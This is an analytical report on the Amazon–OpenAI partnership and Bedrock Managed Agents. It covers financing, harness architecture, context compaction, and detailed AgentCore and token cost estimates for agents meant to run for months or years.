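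Amazon (2026) says in its third-quarter results that its Strands harness, which is software, lowers the cost of agent tasks by 32 per cent compared with other harnesses by using fewer tokens with the same models. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI cut the price of two models on 30 July. A lower price alone does not show which chips made it possible, or whether the seller accepted a smaller profit.

Even a large saving on chips might reduce the customer's bill only moderately. Suppose computing makes up 60 per cent of the price of a token and Trainium reduces that part by 30 per cent. If AWS and OpenAI passed on the whole saving, an agent that used $1,000 of tokens a year would cost $820, so an extra agent would still be far from free. Some of the promised capacity is also not yet available, because it includes Trainium4 chips.

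### Amazon as investor, supplier and distributor

OpenAI gained money, computing capacity and access to companies that already keep their data and software at AWS. Jassy argued on an earnings call that customers want inference close to their other applications and most of the value companies get from AI will come through agents. Amazon gained the models that Bedrock lacked and a second large AI lab committed to Trainium. Amazon already had a similar relationship with Anthropic, which uses AWS's cloud and chips. According to Calcbench, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at about $74 billion at the end of March 2026.

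OpenAI's commitments are large even for AWS. If OpenAI spent the $38 billion evenly over seven years and the further $100 billion over eight, it would pay about $18 billion a year while both ran. AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39 per cent from a year earlier, and operating income of $17.8 billion. At that rate of sales, OpenAI would account for almost a tenth of AWS's revenue. AWS's backlog of work contracted for but not yet delivered was $496 billion in the second quarter, according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Amazon's earnings call.

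The worry about circular financing is that Amazon gives OpenAI money, OpenAI spends it at AWS, and AWS reports the payments as sales. Those sales are real, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to a customer Amazon has not funded. Even if OpenAI spent the full $50 billion investment at AWS, it would still need another $88 billion from other sources to meet its commitment.

A larger danger may be that Amazon's risks are linked. If OpenAI ran short of money, Amazon could lose a major customer while its shares in OpenAI fell in value, and it would still own data centres built partly for OpenAI. Amazon is already spending heavily. In Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026), the analyst Jeremy Roberts notes that AWS added about $147 billion of property and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, against sales of $125.8 billion. He warns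 of "margin pressure" if growth slows. Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated over the twelve months to September.

Amazon publicly defends the spending by saying customers want the capacity. Jassy told CNBC in February that Amazon's projections already included the OpenAI partnership when it announced plans for $200 billion of capital spending in 2026. Amazon said with that announcement that it expected a "strong long-term return on invested capital", and it later raised the planned spending to $220 billion. In October, Jassy said the investment in AWS "is working" and projected growth of more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028.

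The best support for this defence is spending by other customers. Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock in the third quarter as a year earlier, and few of those companies can depend on Amazon's investment to pay their bills. This is good evidence of wider demand for AI services, but it only partly addresses the circularity concern. Amazon reported AWS's sales as a single figure, without showing how much came from OpenAI or how fast AWS would have grown without it.

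The financing also makes low prices harder for customers to interpret. A low price might reflect efficient chips or investors' willingness to accept losses while the companies compete for business. The difference would matter little for an agent that handles one transaction and shuts down, but a company that builds its purchasing around a contract agent for several years would be more exposed if the price later rose.

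## April to December 2026: the agent service AWS and OpenAI built

The partnership's first agent service, Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, reached customers on 28 April 2026, the day after Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) presents it alongside OpenAI's latest models and Codex. The service runs OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own harness inside AWS, so a customer can set up an agent without writing an agent loop. It is the closest AWS product to the "next-generation harness for fully managed agents" that Wood described in September.

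### Seven months in preview

AWS decides which customers can take part in a limited preview. The companies opened the preview more widely on 29 September at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, six days after CRN published its interview with Wood. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) still described the service as in "public preview". Wood had called the joint work an "ongoing engineering project", so the preview may include only part of what he had in mind.

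OpenAI's models have been released faster than the agent service, which is still in preview. According to Amazon (2026), GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex rolled out on Bedrock in June, and GPT-6 Astra became generally available there on 8 September. AgentCore went from preview to general availability in three months, and AWS's own harness took about two. The longer preview should matter to a company that wants an agent to work for years, because AWS can still change the features and prices of a service in preview. It isn't proof of trouble, particularly when OpenAI has replaced its leading models more than once since April.

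### The Stateful Runtime Environment under a new name

In February, Amazon and OpenAI promised a Stateful Runtime Environment within a few months. Neither company used that name when it announced Managed Agents. Davide Gallitelli (2026), who compared AWS's agent services on a personal blog in April, expected the runtime to arrive later and add state that persists across sessions.

The descriptions match closely:

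| What OpenAI promised in February | What AWS and OpenAI say about Managed Agents |
|---|---|
| A joint design by Amazon and OpenAI | AWS and OpenAI developed it jointly |
| Runs inside the customer's AWS environment | The agent runtime and the model both run inside AWS |
| Carries forward memory and history | Preserves context, with memory managed by the runtime |
| Carries forward the state of tools and workflows | Coordinates tools and continues through long assignments |
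| Carries forward identity and permission limits | Each agent has its own AWS identity and defined permissions |

The right-hand column comes mainly from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*. The columns match least closely on tools and workflows, because a service can coordinate tools without saving a half-finished workflow. Still, Managed Agents is almost certainly the February project under a new name. In its guide to using its models on Bedrock, OpenAI directs customers who want managed agent sessions to this service and mentions no other.

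In February, Microsoft and OpenAI had said that any stateless calls to OpenAI's models arising from the Amazon work would run on Azure. That changed two months later, when AWS could promise that all inference for Managed Agents would run on Bedrock.

### One price list, from request to log entry

A supplier might email the contract agent, running on Managed Agents, a new price list with rises of 5 per cent. OpenAI explains the Codex harness most fully for its Agents API, which runs the same harness on OpenAI's own cloud. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the service's launch as a public beta on 10 September. AWS's version may differ in its details, but the main steps in handling the email should be much the same.

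The company's software first sends the email to the agent's session. OpenAI uses "session" more broadly than AgentCore does. In OpenAI's *Agents API*, a session is a "durable instance of an agent" that works on one task after another, so it could outlast many AgentCore machines. A message to an idle session starts a new turn. If the supplier sends a corrected list two minutes later, while the agent is still working, the software can forward it immediately and the agent will take it into account in the same turn.

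OpenAI also tells developers to attach a unique key to each message so the agent does not treat a resent email as a second price list. The key does not prevent duplicate orders, so each order needs its own reference number.

The harness then builds the prompt and sends it to the model on Bedrock. By default, AWS does not share the content of these requests and responses with OpenAI.

When the model outputs a request for the contract, the harness needs a computer on which to open the file. AWS says AgentCore provides one by default, which implies that customers will have other choices. OpenAI's *Architecture* explains how such choices work on OpenAI's cloud. A customer can connect its own machine by running a small program called an executor, which carries out the harness's commands. The contract then stays on the customer's machine, though any text the agent reads from it still goes to the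 model. The customer is also responsible for starting the machine, reconnecting it after a fault and saving its files.

The executor needs a key to connect, and code written by the agent can read that key. OpenAI therefore tells customers to use a key whose only permission is to connect a machine. An attacker who tricked the agent into revealing that key could not use it to start other agents or read their conversations.

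Other tools may run in the company's own software, such as a function that looks up last year's orders. The harness sends a request to run the function and waits for the result. If the company's software is down, the agent can keep waiting, and if nobody checks it for weeks, it may spend most of that time stuck on one request.

The harness saves the agent's messages and tool calls as the agent works. The company's software can also follow a live stream of events. If the software disconnects, OpenAI does not replay the events it missed, so it has to fetch the saved record.

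Finally, AWS logs each action under the agent's own identity. An auditor should be able to see that the contract agent, rather than the employee who set it up, opened the contract and drafted an objection. The log is less useful for telling whether the job went well. OpenAI warns that an agent can complete a turn even if one of its tools failed. For example, the email tool might fail, and the supplier would never receive the objection.

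The companies divide the work as follows:

| Part | Who designed it | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI | AWS, on Bedrock |
| Codex harness | OpenAI | AWS |
| Default computing environment | AWS | AWS |
| Identity and action logs | AWS | AWS, with permissions set by the customer |
| Contract files, purchasing software and instructions | The customer | The customer |

OpenAI operates both the harness and the models for the Agents API itself, so customers can use the same harness without AWS. This makes OpenAI both AWS's partner and its competitor. In February, Jassy had said there was nothing else like the planned runtime. When AWS and OpenAI widened the preview, OpenAI had already been selling something similar directly for almost three weeks.

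### What compaction keeps and drops

A long negotiation might not fit in the model's context window, because every email, contract and tool result adds to the history. The Agents API automatically compacts that history as it nears the limit, so developers don't have to write their own software to do it.

The table shows an invented but plausible result after the agent has negotiated with a supplier for three weeks. A real summary would depend on the model and the task.

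| In the history | After compaction |
|---|---|
| A manager's instruction to accept no rise above 3 per cent | "Limit: 3 per cent" |
| The full text of a 60-page contract | The file name and a note that clause 14 caps price rises |
| Twelve emails from the supplier | "Supplier first asked for 5 per cent, now offers 4" |
| A remark in one email that the supplier's sales director leaves in June | Nothing |
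| Two failed attempts to log in to the supplier's website | Nothing |
| A draft reply saved as a file | The file name |

Most of these losses do little harm. The agent can reopen the contract and the draft, and if it forgets the failed logins, it might waste a few minutes trying the website again. Losing the remark about the sales director could do more harm, because the remark might be a good reason to wait until July before making a final offer, and nothing in the summary would prompt the agent to look for it.

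The company can still recover the email, because the Agents API keeps saved messages separately from the model's current context. The agent would need a tool to search them and a reason to search. Later compactions can lose more information, since each one may summarise an earlier summary. A summary could keep "Limit: 3 per cent" but omit that it came from the manager, and the agent might then treat it as an opening position it is free to change.

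How often this happens depends on how much the agent works. GPT-6 Astra's context window on Bedrock is 1,050,000 tokens. If the contract agent takes 20 steps a day and each adds 1,000 tokens, it will fill the window in about 52 days and need six compactions in a year. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds will add 8.64 million tokens a day and need about 3,000. (Both figures assume that the harness waits until the window is full and that summaries take up almost no space.)

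If a detail has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each handover, as in the earlier illustration, it has a 99.4 per cent chance of surviving six compactions and a 5 per cent chance of surviving 3,000. A standing assignment with little daily work is therefore much easier to sustain for a year than continuous work, even with the same harness.

### Keeping material out of the history

The harness also has several ways to slow the growth of the history. One is to store procedures as skills, which are sets of instructions that the agent loads when they are relevant. The company could write a skill for price rises, with instructions to find the cap, compare the new price with the last invoice and ask a manager before accepting anything above 3 per cent. Compaction can't gradually erase the skill because it is stored outside the conversation, so it is a much safer place for a permanent rule than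 a message sent in January.

Tools take up space too, because the model needs a description of each one to use it. If the company had 200 tools and each description took 300 tokens, the descriptions would take up 60,000 tokens before the agent read any of the supplier's email. With tool search, the harness loads descriptions only as the agent needs them, so if it needed five, they would take 1,500 tokens. OpenAI says tool search also preserves the model's cache.

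Results can be much larger than descriptions. An agent that read 400 invoices of 2,000 tokens each would use 800,000 tokens, more than three-quarters of GPT-6 Astra's window. The Agents API lets the agent write code that calls the invoice tool repeatedly, compares the prices and returns only the invoices that exceed the cap, so the rest never enter the history. However, the agent may not notice a mistake in the code, because it never sees the invoices that the code wrongly skipped.

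For work that requires reading, the agent can delegate to subagents, each with its own context window. A yearly review of 300 contracts at 30,000 tokens each would total 9 million tokens, far too many for one window. If each contract went to a subagent that returned a 500-token note, the main agent would receive only 150,000 tokens. The subagents would still read all 9 million, so delegation saves space and time more than money. Like compaction, it can also lose important details. A subagent looking for price caps might leave out an unusual termination clause, and the main agent would have no sign that the clause existed.

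AWS advertises several of these abilities for Managed Agents, including memory, skills and the coordination of specialised agents, but it is unclear whether they all work as they do on OpenAI's cloud. In its guide to Bedrock, OpenAI lists delegation, tool calls made through code and mid-turn messages among the features missing from its Responses API there, which is the interface for calling a model directly. Managed Agents may still have some of these features, because a harness can supply them itself, for example by starting a second agent loop.

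### Three ways to run an agent on AWS

Gallitelli's April comparison sorts AWS's options by who supplies the agent loop. A customer can write its own, use AWS's harness, which AWS built on its Strands agent framework, or use OpenAI's. His technical comparison remains useful, but AWS has since changed the status of two of the options:

| | Customer's own loop on AgentCore | AWS's managed harness | Bedrock Managed Agents |
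|---|---|---|---|
| What runs the loop | The customer's code | AWS's Strands framework | OpenAI's Codex harness |
| What the customer supplies | All the agent's code | A choice of model, instructions and tools | A configuration |
| Models | Any | Models on Bedrock, plus OpenAI's and Google's Gemini models | OpenAI's models |
| Status in April 2026 | Generally available | Preview | Limited preview |
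| Status in December 2026 | Generally available | Generally available | Public preview |

In April, only the customer's own loop was ready for important work. It also offers the most control, because a programmer can require every order above $10,000 to go to a manager before the software takes any other step. In AWS's harness, the model chooses the next step, so the company would have to enforce that rule elsewhere, such as in the agent's permissions. But a customer who writes a loop has to build the error handling, context management and everything else that a harness provides. Gallitelli estimates that the initial work takes an engineer several weeks. Someone would then have to maintain the software for as long as the agent runs, which could be years.

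AWS's harness removes most of this work and lets the customer choose a different model, set of tools or time limit for each call. The contract agent could use a cheap model to sort incoming emails and a more capable one to interpret a disputed clause. The harness can also pause and call the customer's own software to perform a task, so the agent can use a private database without giving AWS's machine direct access to it.

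OpenAI's harness may have an advantage because its developers also train the models and can adjust the two together. Gallitelli thinks this will probably get more out of each token than a generic loop would, which is a reasonable argument, but he could not test it in April. In support, OpenAI quotes Jack Weissenberger, the chief technology officer of Ciridae, who says that moving to the Agents API raised the company's evaluation score from 0.71 to 0.85. As evidence against it, Amazon attributes a 32 per cent cost saving to its Strands harness.

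Neither figure shows which harness would suit the contract agent better. Weissenberger's figure compares OpenAI's harness with Ciridae's previous system. It comes from a quotation that OpenAI chose to publish, and the quotation does not describe the test. Amazon's figure concerns cost, and a cheaper agent could still make more mistakes. A fair test would run both harnesses with the same OpenAI model on the same tasks and measure cost and errors.

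For an agent meant to last several years, being able to change models may matter more than a small difference in performance today. The leading model changes often, and a company that uses Managed Agents can't switch to Claude or Gemini without moving its agent elsewhere. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced a separate service for Claude on 2 December. OpenAI has reduced the risk of lock-in a little by making the Codex harness open source. A customer can inspect the harness's core logic and could perhaps run its own copy if AWS withdrew the managed service, but it would still need to move the agent's memories and conversation history.

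AWS's harness probably suits the contract agent best, because it is generally available and lets the company change models. A company that already relies on Codex for long, difficult jobs has a better reason to try Managed Agents.

### Duration, regions and models

AWS gives no maximum duration for Managed Agents on the product page. OpenAI says the Agents API's infrastructure keeps agents running reliably "for days", well short of the "years" Wood mentioned 13 days later. The underlying machines probably have AgentCore's usual limits of eight hours or 14 days. An OpenAI session can continue on a new machine, so an agent can keep working on its assignment after a machine reaches its limit.

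The Agents API can also schedule agents, which fits two of the possible meanings of "runs for years". A developer can have an agent start work every morning in a new session, which amounts to a standing assignment and leaves no old history to compact. The agent can also resume an existing conversation each morning. This is chained work, in which the agent remembers more but depends on repeated summaries.

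Another drawback of old sessions is that changes to a saved agent apply only to new sessions. A developer can switch an existing session to a newer model, but if the developer revises the saved agent's instructions in March, a session that began in January will not pick them up automatically. Starting a new session solves this if the developer has kept the important facts outside the old conversation.

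AWS does not list regions on the product page either, and the regions of the underlying services are only a rough guide. AWS added Northern California and Hyderabad to AgentCore's regions in August (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore expands to two new regions*, 2026). An agent also needs a model, and one of Bedrock's two interfaces for OpenAI's models offers GPT-6 Astra only in Oregon. The other can route requests across regions. A company in Hyderabad might therefore keep its agent's files nearby while the model processes their contents in another country. OpenAI advises customers with location requirements to check where Bedrock sends their requests rather than rely on the region in the web address.

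The Agents API is more restrictive, since it supports data residency only in the United States. It also doesn't support zero data retention, which means the provider stores no requests or responses. Bedrock offers zero data retention for some direct calls to OpenAI's models, but this would be hard to combine with an agent that has to remember a negotiation from one month to the next.

In April, Managed Agents ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. AWS now refers only to "OpenAI models" on the product page. Customers can call newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly through Bedrock, but Managed Agents may not support all of them. OpenAI has a separate guide to managed agent sessions on AWS, which may document limits that AWS's product page omits.

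### Evidence of adoption

AWS's most prominent endorsement comes from Joe Inzerillo, Salesforce's president of enterprise and AI technology, who calls Managed Agents "a really exciting step forward in agent infrastructure". Salesforce has a good understanding of what businesses need from agents, but it is also a partner of both AWS and OpenAI, and Inzerillo uses the endorsement to promote Salesforce's own Headless 360 product. He describes what joint customers can do with the service but doesn't say how many agents have run or for how long.

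Box, which stores and manages documents for businesses, endorsed the service on the day it launched, when few customers could have used it yet. Its chief technology officer, Ben Kus, predicted agents that would "continuously learn what works over time".

OpenAI made its broadest claim on 1 December, writing that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" in less than six months on Bedrock. The claim covers all use of OpenAI's models there, from short questions to coding with Codex, and doesn't separate out Managed Agents. Fast growth is also easier from a low starting point. A rise in monthly sales from $1 million to $10 million is tenfold growth, while a rise from $100 million to $200 million is only a doubling, even though it adds about eleven times as much revenue.

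In April, OpenAI reported more than 4 million weekly Codex users in its announcement of the AWS launch (OpenAI, 2026). This is good evidence that the harness works well enough for people to keep using it, mostly for tasks they can check themselves. It is much weaker evidence of how well an agent would handle supplier emails for a year with nobody watching. For prospective customers to judge that, AWS would need to publish figures such as how many Managed Agents sessions are still in use after several months and how often a person has had to step in.

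## Autumn 2026: what a year of running would cost

AWS's product page for Bedrock Managed Agents gives no price. The closest guide to a customer's bill is what AWS charges for AgentCore and the Bedrock models, which the service runs on. AWS could add a fee for the harness, though its similar service for Claude costs nothing beyond the models and AWS resources it uses, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

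At these prices, keeping a small agent available for a year costs tens or hundreds of dollars. The cost of the model varies far more, from less than $10 a year to tens of thousands, depending on which model the agent uses and how much text it rereads.

### What AgentCore charges for waiting

AgentCore bills separately for processor time and memory, and measures both by the second. Processor time is priced per vCPU-hour, which is one virtual processor working for an hour. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, processor use falls to zero while an agent waits for a model, a tool or a database, so the customer pays nothing for the processor unless another program is running in the background.

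AWS bills for at least 128 MB of memory until the session ends, even when the agent is idle. The charge for an idle agent can therefore get close to zero, but it reaches zero only when the machine shuts down.

AWS sells two versions of this service, with a discount on the newer one for customers who commit to a minimum:

| | V1 | V2 | V2 with a committed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, per vCPU-hour | $0.0895 | $0.1276 | $0.0997 |
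| Memory, per GB-hour | $0.00945 | $0.0169 | $0.0132 |
| Memory billed while idle | Probably the session's peak so far | Current use, after AWS reclaims idle memory | At least the baseline |

V1 is the default, according to AWS. V2 costs 43 per cent more for processor time and 79 per cent more for memory, but after 120 seconds it takes back memory the agent is not using.

V1 very probably still bills for peak memory. Under this rule, if an agent briefly needs 2.5 GB to process a long contract, the customer pays for 2.5 GB until the session ends. AWS now states the rule only for AgentCore's browser and code-running tools, which have the same rates as V1, but InfoQ (2026) reported in August that microVMs in general billed for peak memory.

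AWS had promised the discount by October 2026, but it arrived slightly late and appears in the November release notes as "resource configurations". Customers choose a baseline of at least 0.25 vCPU and 1 GB and pay for it until the session ends, whether or not they use it. The smallest baseline costs about $334 a year. Even the discounted rates are higher than V1's ordinary rates.

### Ten busy minutes

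To illustrate the V2 prices, AWS describes a customer support agent whose sessions last ten minutes. In each session the agent queries the model ten times and makes ten tool calls. It uses one vCPU for one minute in total and waits for the other nine. It uses 1 GB of memory for five minutes, and 2 GB and 2.5 GB for two and a half minutes each.

Under V2, the processor costs $0.0021 and the memory $0.0046, or about $0.0067 in total. The same session would cost about $0.0041 under V1 if memory use only rose. Even if memory use had jumped to 2.5 GB at the start and V1 had charged for that peak throughout, the total would have been only $0.0054. V2 is therefore more expensive for short, busy sessions. AWS's example of a million sessions a month would cost $6,703 under V2 and about $4,051 under V1.

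These totals leave out the ten calls to the model, which can easily cost more than everything else in the session.

### A year of mostly waiting

V2 does better when an agent spends most of its time idle. Consider an agent that stays available all year but is active only 5 per cent of the time. It uses one vCPU and 2.5 GB while active, and 128 MB and no processor time while idle. In an eight-hour session, it is active for 24 minutes:

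| | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | $0.036 | $0.051 |
| Memory while active | $0.009 | $0.017 |
| Memory while idle | $0.180 | $0.016 |
| Total for eight hours | $0.225 | $0.084 |
| Total for a year (1,095 sessions) | $246 | $92 |

The V1 column assumes that the agent reaches its peak early in each session. The V2 column leaves out the 120-second delay before AWS reclaims memory and assumes that the idle agent fits into 128 MB. The 128 MB figure may be optimistic, because AWS includes its own system overhead in the memory it bills for. If the idle agent used 512 MB instead, the V2 total would rise by about $53.

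V2's advantage also depends on how the agent's work is spread over the day. An agent that works for six seconds every two minutes is also active 5 per cent of the time, but its idle periods last only 114 seconds, so AWS never reclaims the memory. Running it for a year would cost about $426 under V2 and $246 under V1.

For many agents, the idle timer matters more than the choice of version. The next table shows yearly costs for an agent that wakes every hour and works for three minutes. It includes the 120-second delay but not the time needed to start new machines:

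| What happens after each task | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| The machine shuts down after 1 idle minute | $53 | $81 |
| The machine shuts down after 15 idle minutes (the default) | $101 | $91 |
| The machine stays on until the next task | $246 | $104 |

The cheapest option is V1 with the shortest timer. It saves about $50 a year compared with keeping a V2 machine on, but the agent has to restore its files every hour. The committed baseline is a poor fit for this agent because it would bring the cost of an always-available machine to about $375. An agent with the same memory and processor needs would have to be active about half the time before the commitment cost less than ordinary V2 prices.

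The contract agent needs far less computing. If it runs five minutes a day with the default timer, its computing would cost about $6 a year under either version, even if it kept the processor busy for all five minutes.

### Renting a whole server

Runtime instances follow the older cloud model, in which the customer pays for a server even when it is idle. AWS's pricing example uses a c7g.2xlarge, a server with eight vCPUs and 16 GB of memory. It costs $0.289 an hour plus a 12 per cent management fee, or about $2,835 for a year of continuous use.

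If the maximum of 20 agents share one session, that cost falls to $142 each. That is less than V1 charges for the always-available agent above, but more than V2's $92. Matching V2 would take 31 agents, well over the limit. Memory would also be tight, because the server could hold only five such agents at full size alongside 15 idle ones. If all 20 received work at once, most would have to wait.

InfoQ reports that a cost analysis by eCorpIT similarly found that microVMs can be cheaper for agents with low processor use and long idle gaps. Under heavy use, they cost more. Eight vCPUs and 16 GB of memory, fully used, would cost $1.29 an hour at V2's rates, four times the price of the server. According to AWS, companies can also apply existing EC2 discounts to the server, but not to the management fee.

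### Smaller charges that add up

Most of AgentCore's other services cost little for one agent. If the hourly agent made five tool calls each time it woke, Gateway would cost about 22 cents a year. AWS does not charge for managed session storage during the preview, but it could start charging once the feature is generally available.

Long-term memory is unusual because its cost grows with the agent's age. AWS charges $0.75 a month for every 1,000 records that its built-in strategies extract. If an agent added one record an hour, its memory would cost about $39 in the first year and $118 in the second, because the older records remain. The expiry dates that AWS introduced in October would limit this growth, but the agent would lose the expired records.

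Checking an agent's work can cost much more. AWS sells evaluators, which use a language model to score how well an agent performed. In its example, each evaluation reads 15,000 tokens and writes 300, which costs about 4 cents. Applying three evaluators to each of the hourly agent's 8,760 tasks would cost about $1,041 a year, ten times as much as running the machine. AWS's example samples 2 per cent of live conversations. Checking that share of the agent's tasks would cost $21 a year but miss most of the mistakes.

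### What the model adds

Model providers charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. The yearly cost is:

wake-ups × (new input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price)

An agent that wakes every hour wakes 8,760 times a year. Each time, the harness might send the model 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and new material. If the task takes five model calls, the harness sends these tokens once as new input and four times from the cache, for 40,000 cached tokens, ignoring the smaller additions at each step. The model might write 2,000 tokens across the five calls.

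AWS's *Model Pricing*, as it stood in August 2026, gives these prices for OpenAI's models in two eastern US regions. The table predates GPT-6 Astra, so the GPT-5.6 family is the best available guide. Prices are per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Yearly cost of the hourly agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.75 | $0.275 | $16.50 | $626 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.50 | $0.55 | $33.00 | $1,253 |
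| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.50 | $0.55 | $33.00 | $1,253 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.20 | $0.22 | $13.20 | $501 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.22 | $0.022 | $1.32 | $50 |

If an agent keeps a V2 machine on for $104 a year, tokens make up about 92 per cent of the combined bill with Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, and 83 per cent with Terra. Computing costs more than tokens only with Luna, which Amazon recommends for fast, high-volume tasks. For most agents, then, the choice of model affects the bill much more than anything AWS does about idle memory.

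Output is the largest item in Sol's bill, at 46 per cent of the cost, though it makes up less than 4 per cent of the tokens. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens each time instead of 2,000, the yearly total would rise to about $3,565.

For the GPT-5.6 models, AWS charges 25 per cent more than the ordinary input price to write text to the cache. If the agent paid that rate on all its new input, Sol's total would be about $1,373.

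### The cost of a long memory

AWS labels the cache-writing column "30m", which suggests that cached text expires after 30 minutes. This makes little difference when all five model calls happen within a few minutes. But if the 40,000 cached tokens are a conversation from an hour earlier, the cache would have expired and the full input price would apply to all 50,000 tokens, raising Sol's yearly total from $1,253 to about $2,987.

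Suppose the contract agent takes 20 steps a day. Its prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 at each later step, and the model writes 200 tokens per step. One way to run it for years is as a standing assignment, where it begins each day with a fresh prompt and looks up what it needs in the company's files. With Sol, this would cost about 49 cents a day, or $179 a year.

In a chained session, the agent also rereads its earlier conversation at every step. If that history averages 136,000 tokens, rereading it costs full price on the first step of each day and the cached price on the other 19. This adds about $2.17 a day, or $792 a year, for the same amount of new work, and brings the yearly total to roughly $971.

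The average of 136,000 tokens assumes that the harness compacts the history when it reaches 272,000. For longer prompts, up to one million tokens, AWS charges long-context rates, which double Sol's input prices and raise its output price by half. If the hourly agent made one model call each hour with a 400,000-token prompt, and 390,000 of those tokens were still in the cache, it would cost about $5,589 a year. If the cache had expired every time, it would cost about $39,400.

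Customers therefore have a financial reason to compact early. The contract agent, adding 20,000 tokens a day, would reach 272,000 in about two weeks, so avoiding the higher prices would take about 26 compactions a year. Using the full window of a model like GPT-6 Astra would take only six. But each extra compaction is another chance to lose a detail like the condition attached to a discount.

### Loops and spending caps

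A fault can quickly make an agent expensive. For example, a supplier's website might reject the contract agent's password, and the agent might try again every ten seconds. If each attempt adds 1,000 tokens, rereads 100,000 from the cache and produces 200, it costs about 6.7 cents with Sol. Over eight hours, 2,880 attempts would cost $193 in tokens, more than the standing assignment's tokens would cost in a normal year, while the computing for those eight hours would cost less than $2.

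The eight-hour limit on a microVM could end this loop by accident if nothing restarted the agent. On a runtime instance, the loop could run for 14 days and cost about $8,100.

Since August 2026, customers have been able to cap the tokens per minute that pass through AgentCore Gateway, with separate limits for particular callers or models. AWS estimates the size of each request beforehand and corrects the count after the model replies. The hourly agent uses about 17,000 tokens a minute while active, so its owner might set a cap of 20,000. If the cap counts cached tokens, it would slow the password loop to one attempt every five minutes, and the night would cost about $6.

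But a speed limit is a weak substitute for a budget. The hourly agent is active only 5 per cent of the time, so any cap high enough for its normal work leaves room for about 20 times its normal use. An agent that ran at 20,000 tokens a minute all year, with the same mix of input and output, could cost nearly $29,000 with Sol. AWS also designed the limits to "fail open", so if the check breaks, the request goes through. The owner can block an agent completely within 30 seconds by setting its limit to zero, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

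Customers of AWS's own harness can build something closer to a budget. Since September, the harness has been able to call a customer's function before each run or tool call, and the function can block that run or call. A company could use this to track spending and stop the agent at, say, $50 a month. It would have to write the function itself, and AWS does not list the feature on the product page for Managed Agents.

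Agents that can buy things also need a cap on purchases. AgentCore's payments service lets an agent pay for data or software, and checks each session's budget before signing a payment. In AWS's example, 200 agents at a financial firm each handle 15 requests a day, with an average of $2.50 in purchases per request. That comes to $225,000 over a 30-day month, or $1,125 per agent. AWS gives the total as $675,000, apparently because it multiplied the $2.50 by the number of payments, three per request, instead of the number of requests. On either figure, the purchases would cost far more than running the agents, so the session budget would be the most important limit the firm set.

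### Cheaper tokens and more of them

Falling model prices should reduce these bills over several years. Terra's price on Bedrock has already dropped. In July, Amazon described it as half the cost of GPT-5.5, and by August it cost 40 per cent as much, a cut of about a fifth within weeks. Terra was probably one of the two models whose prices OpenAI reduced on 30 July.

However, the savings come from moving to smaller models. A company that always chose the most capable model would have seen its price per token double from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and stay the same with Sol. The better model might finish a task in fewer steps, which would offset some of the increase. AgentCore's rates also rose from V1 to V2. Prices will change many times over the life of an agent meant to run for years, and its owner cannot assume that every change will be a reduction.

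Cheaper tokens also encourage customers to use more of them. If the price fell by a fifth and a company woke its agent every half hour instead of every hour, the bill would rise by 60 per cent. Something similar seems to be happening across Bedrock as a whole. By Amazon's count, Fortune 500 companies' spending there rose nearly sevenfold in a year, even though some models became cheaper. But that figure covers every kind of model use, and some of the growth must come from companies that had barely used Bedrock before, so it is weak evidence of whether the bill for a given agent rose or fell.

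"Elastic pricing" could also mean prices that move with demand, and AWS offers a limited version of this. For some models, including OpenAI's open-weight ones, customers can choose a Flex tier at half the standard price or a Priority tier at a 75 per cent premium. AWS publishes these prices in advance, so they depend on how urgently the customer wants an answer, not on how busy Bedrock is. The contract agent could often use Flex, because most supplier emails can wait. AWS lists no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 models, so Wood's phrase is more naturally read as payment for actual use.

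### When an extra agent costs almost nothing

Wood's "very, very low marginal cost" fairly describes an idle agent. Once the agent's machine has shut down, a company pays nothing for computing or tokens, only for storage. It could set up an agent for each of its 10,000 suppliers and pay very little for the agents whose suppliers never write.

Keeping an idle, minimum-size V2 microVM running costs about $18.50 a year for one agent, or $18.5 million for a million agents. If Modh's forecast of millions of agents in a single enterprise is right, most of them will have to shut down between tasks.

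Running an agent for every transaction can also be cheap relative to the transaction's value. If the support agent in AWS's example used as many tokens per session as the hourly agent uses each time it wakes, a session would cost about 1.2 cents with Luna and 15 cents with Sol, including V2 computing. Either is reasonable for a dispute over a $500 order, but a shop that earns 10 cents on each sale would lose money if it ran a Sol session for every sale.

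The range is even wider for the contract agent. With Luna and a fresh prompt each day, it would cost about $13 a year, $7 for tokens and $6 for computing. With Sol and a long conversation, the total would be about $977. A sensible company might use Luna to sort the emails and Sol only for disputed prices. If Sol were used one day in ten, the total would be roughly $30, provided that Luna correctly flagged the difficult emails.

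The company also has to decide how closely to watch the agent. An employee who checked its work for five minutes a day would spend about 30 hours a year on it. At $40 an hour, that is $1,200, more than even the expensive version of the agent costs to run.

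## 2025 and 2026: how long agents have been shown to work reliably

The contract agent's owner would save the most by checking its work less. Whether that is safe depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, which the figures AI companies often quote rarely measure.

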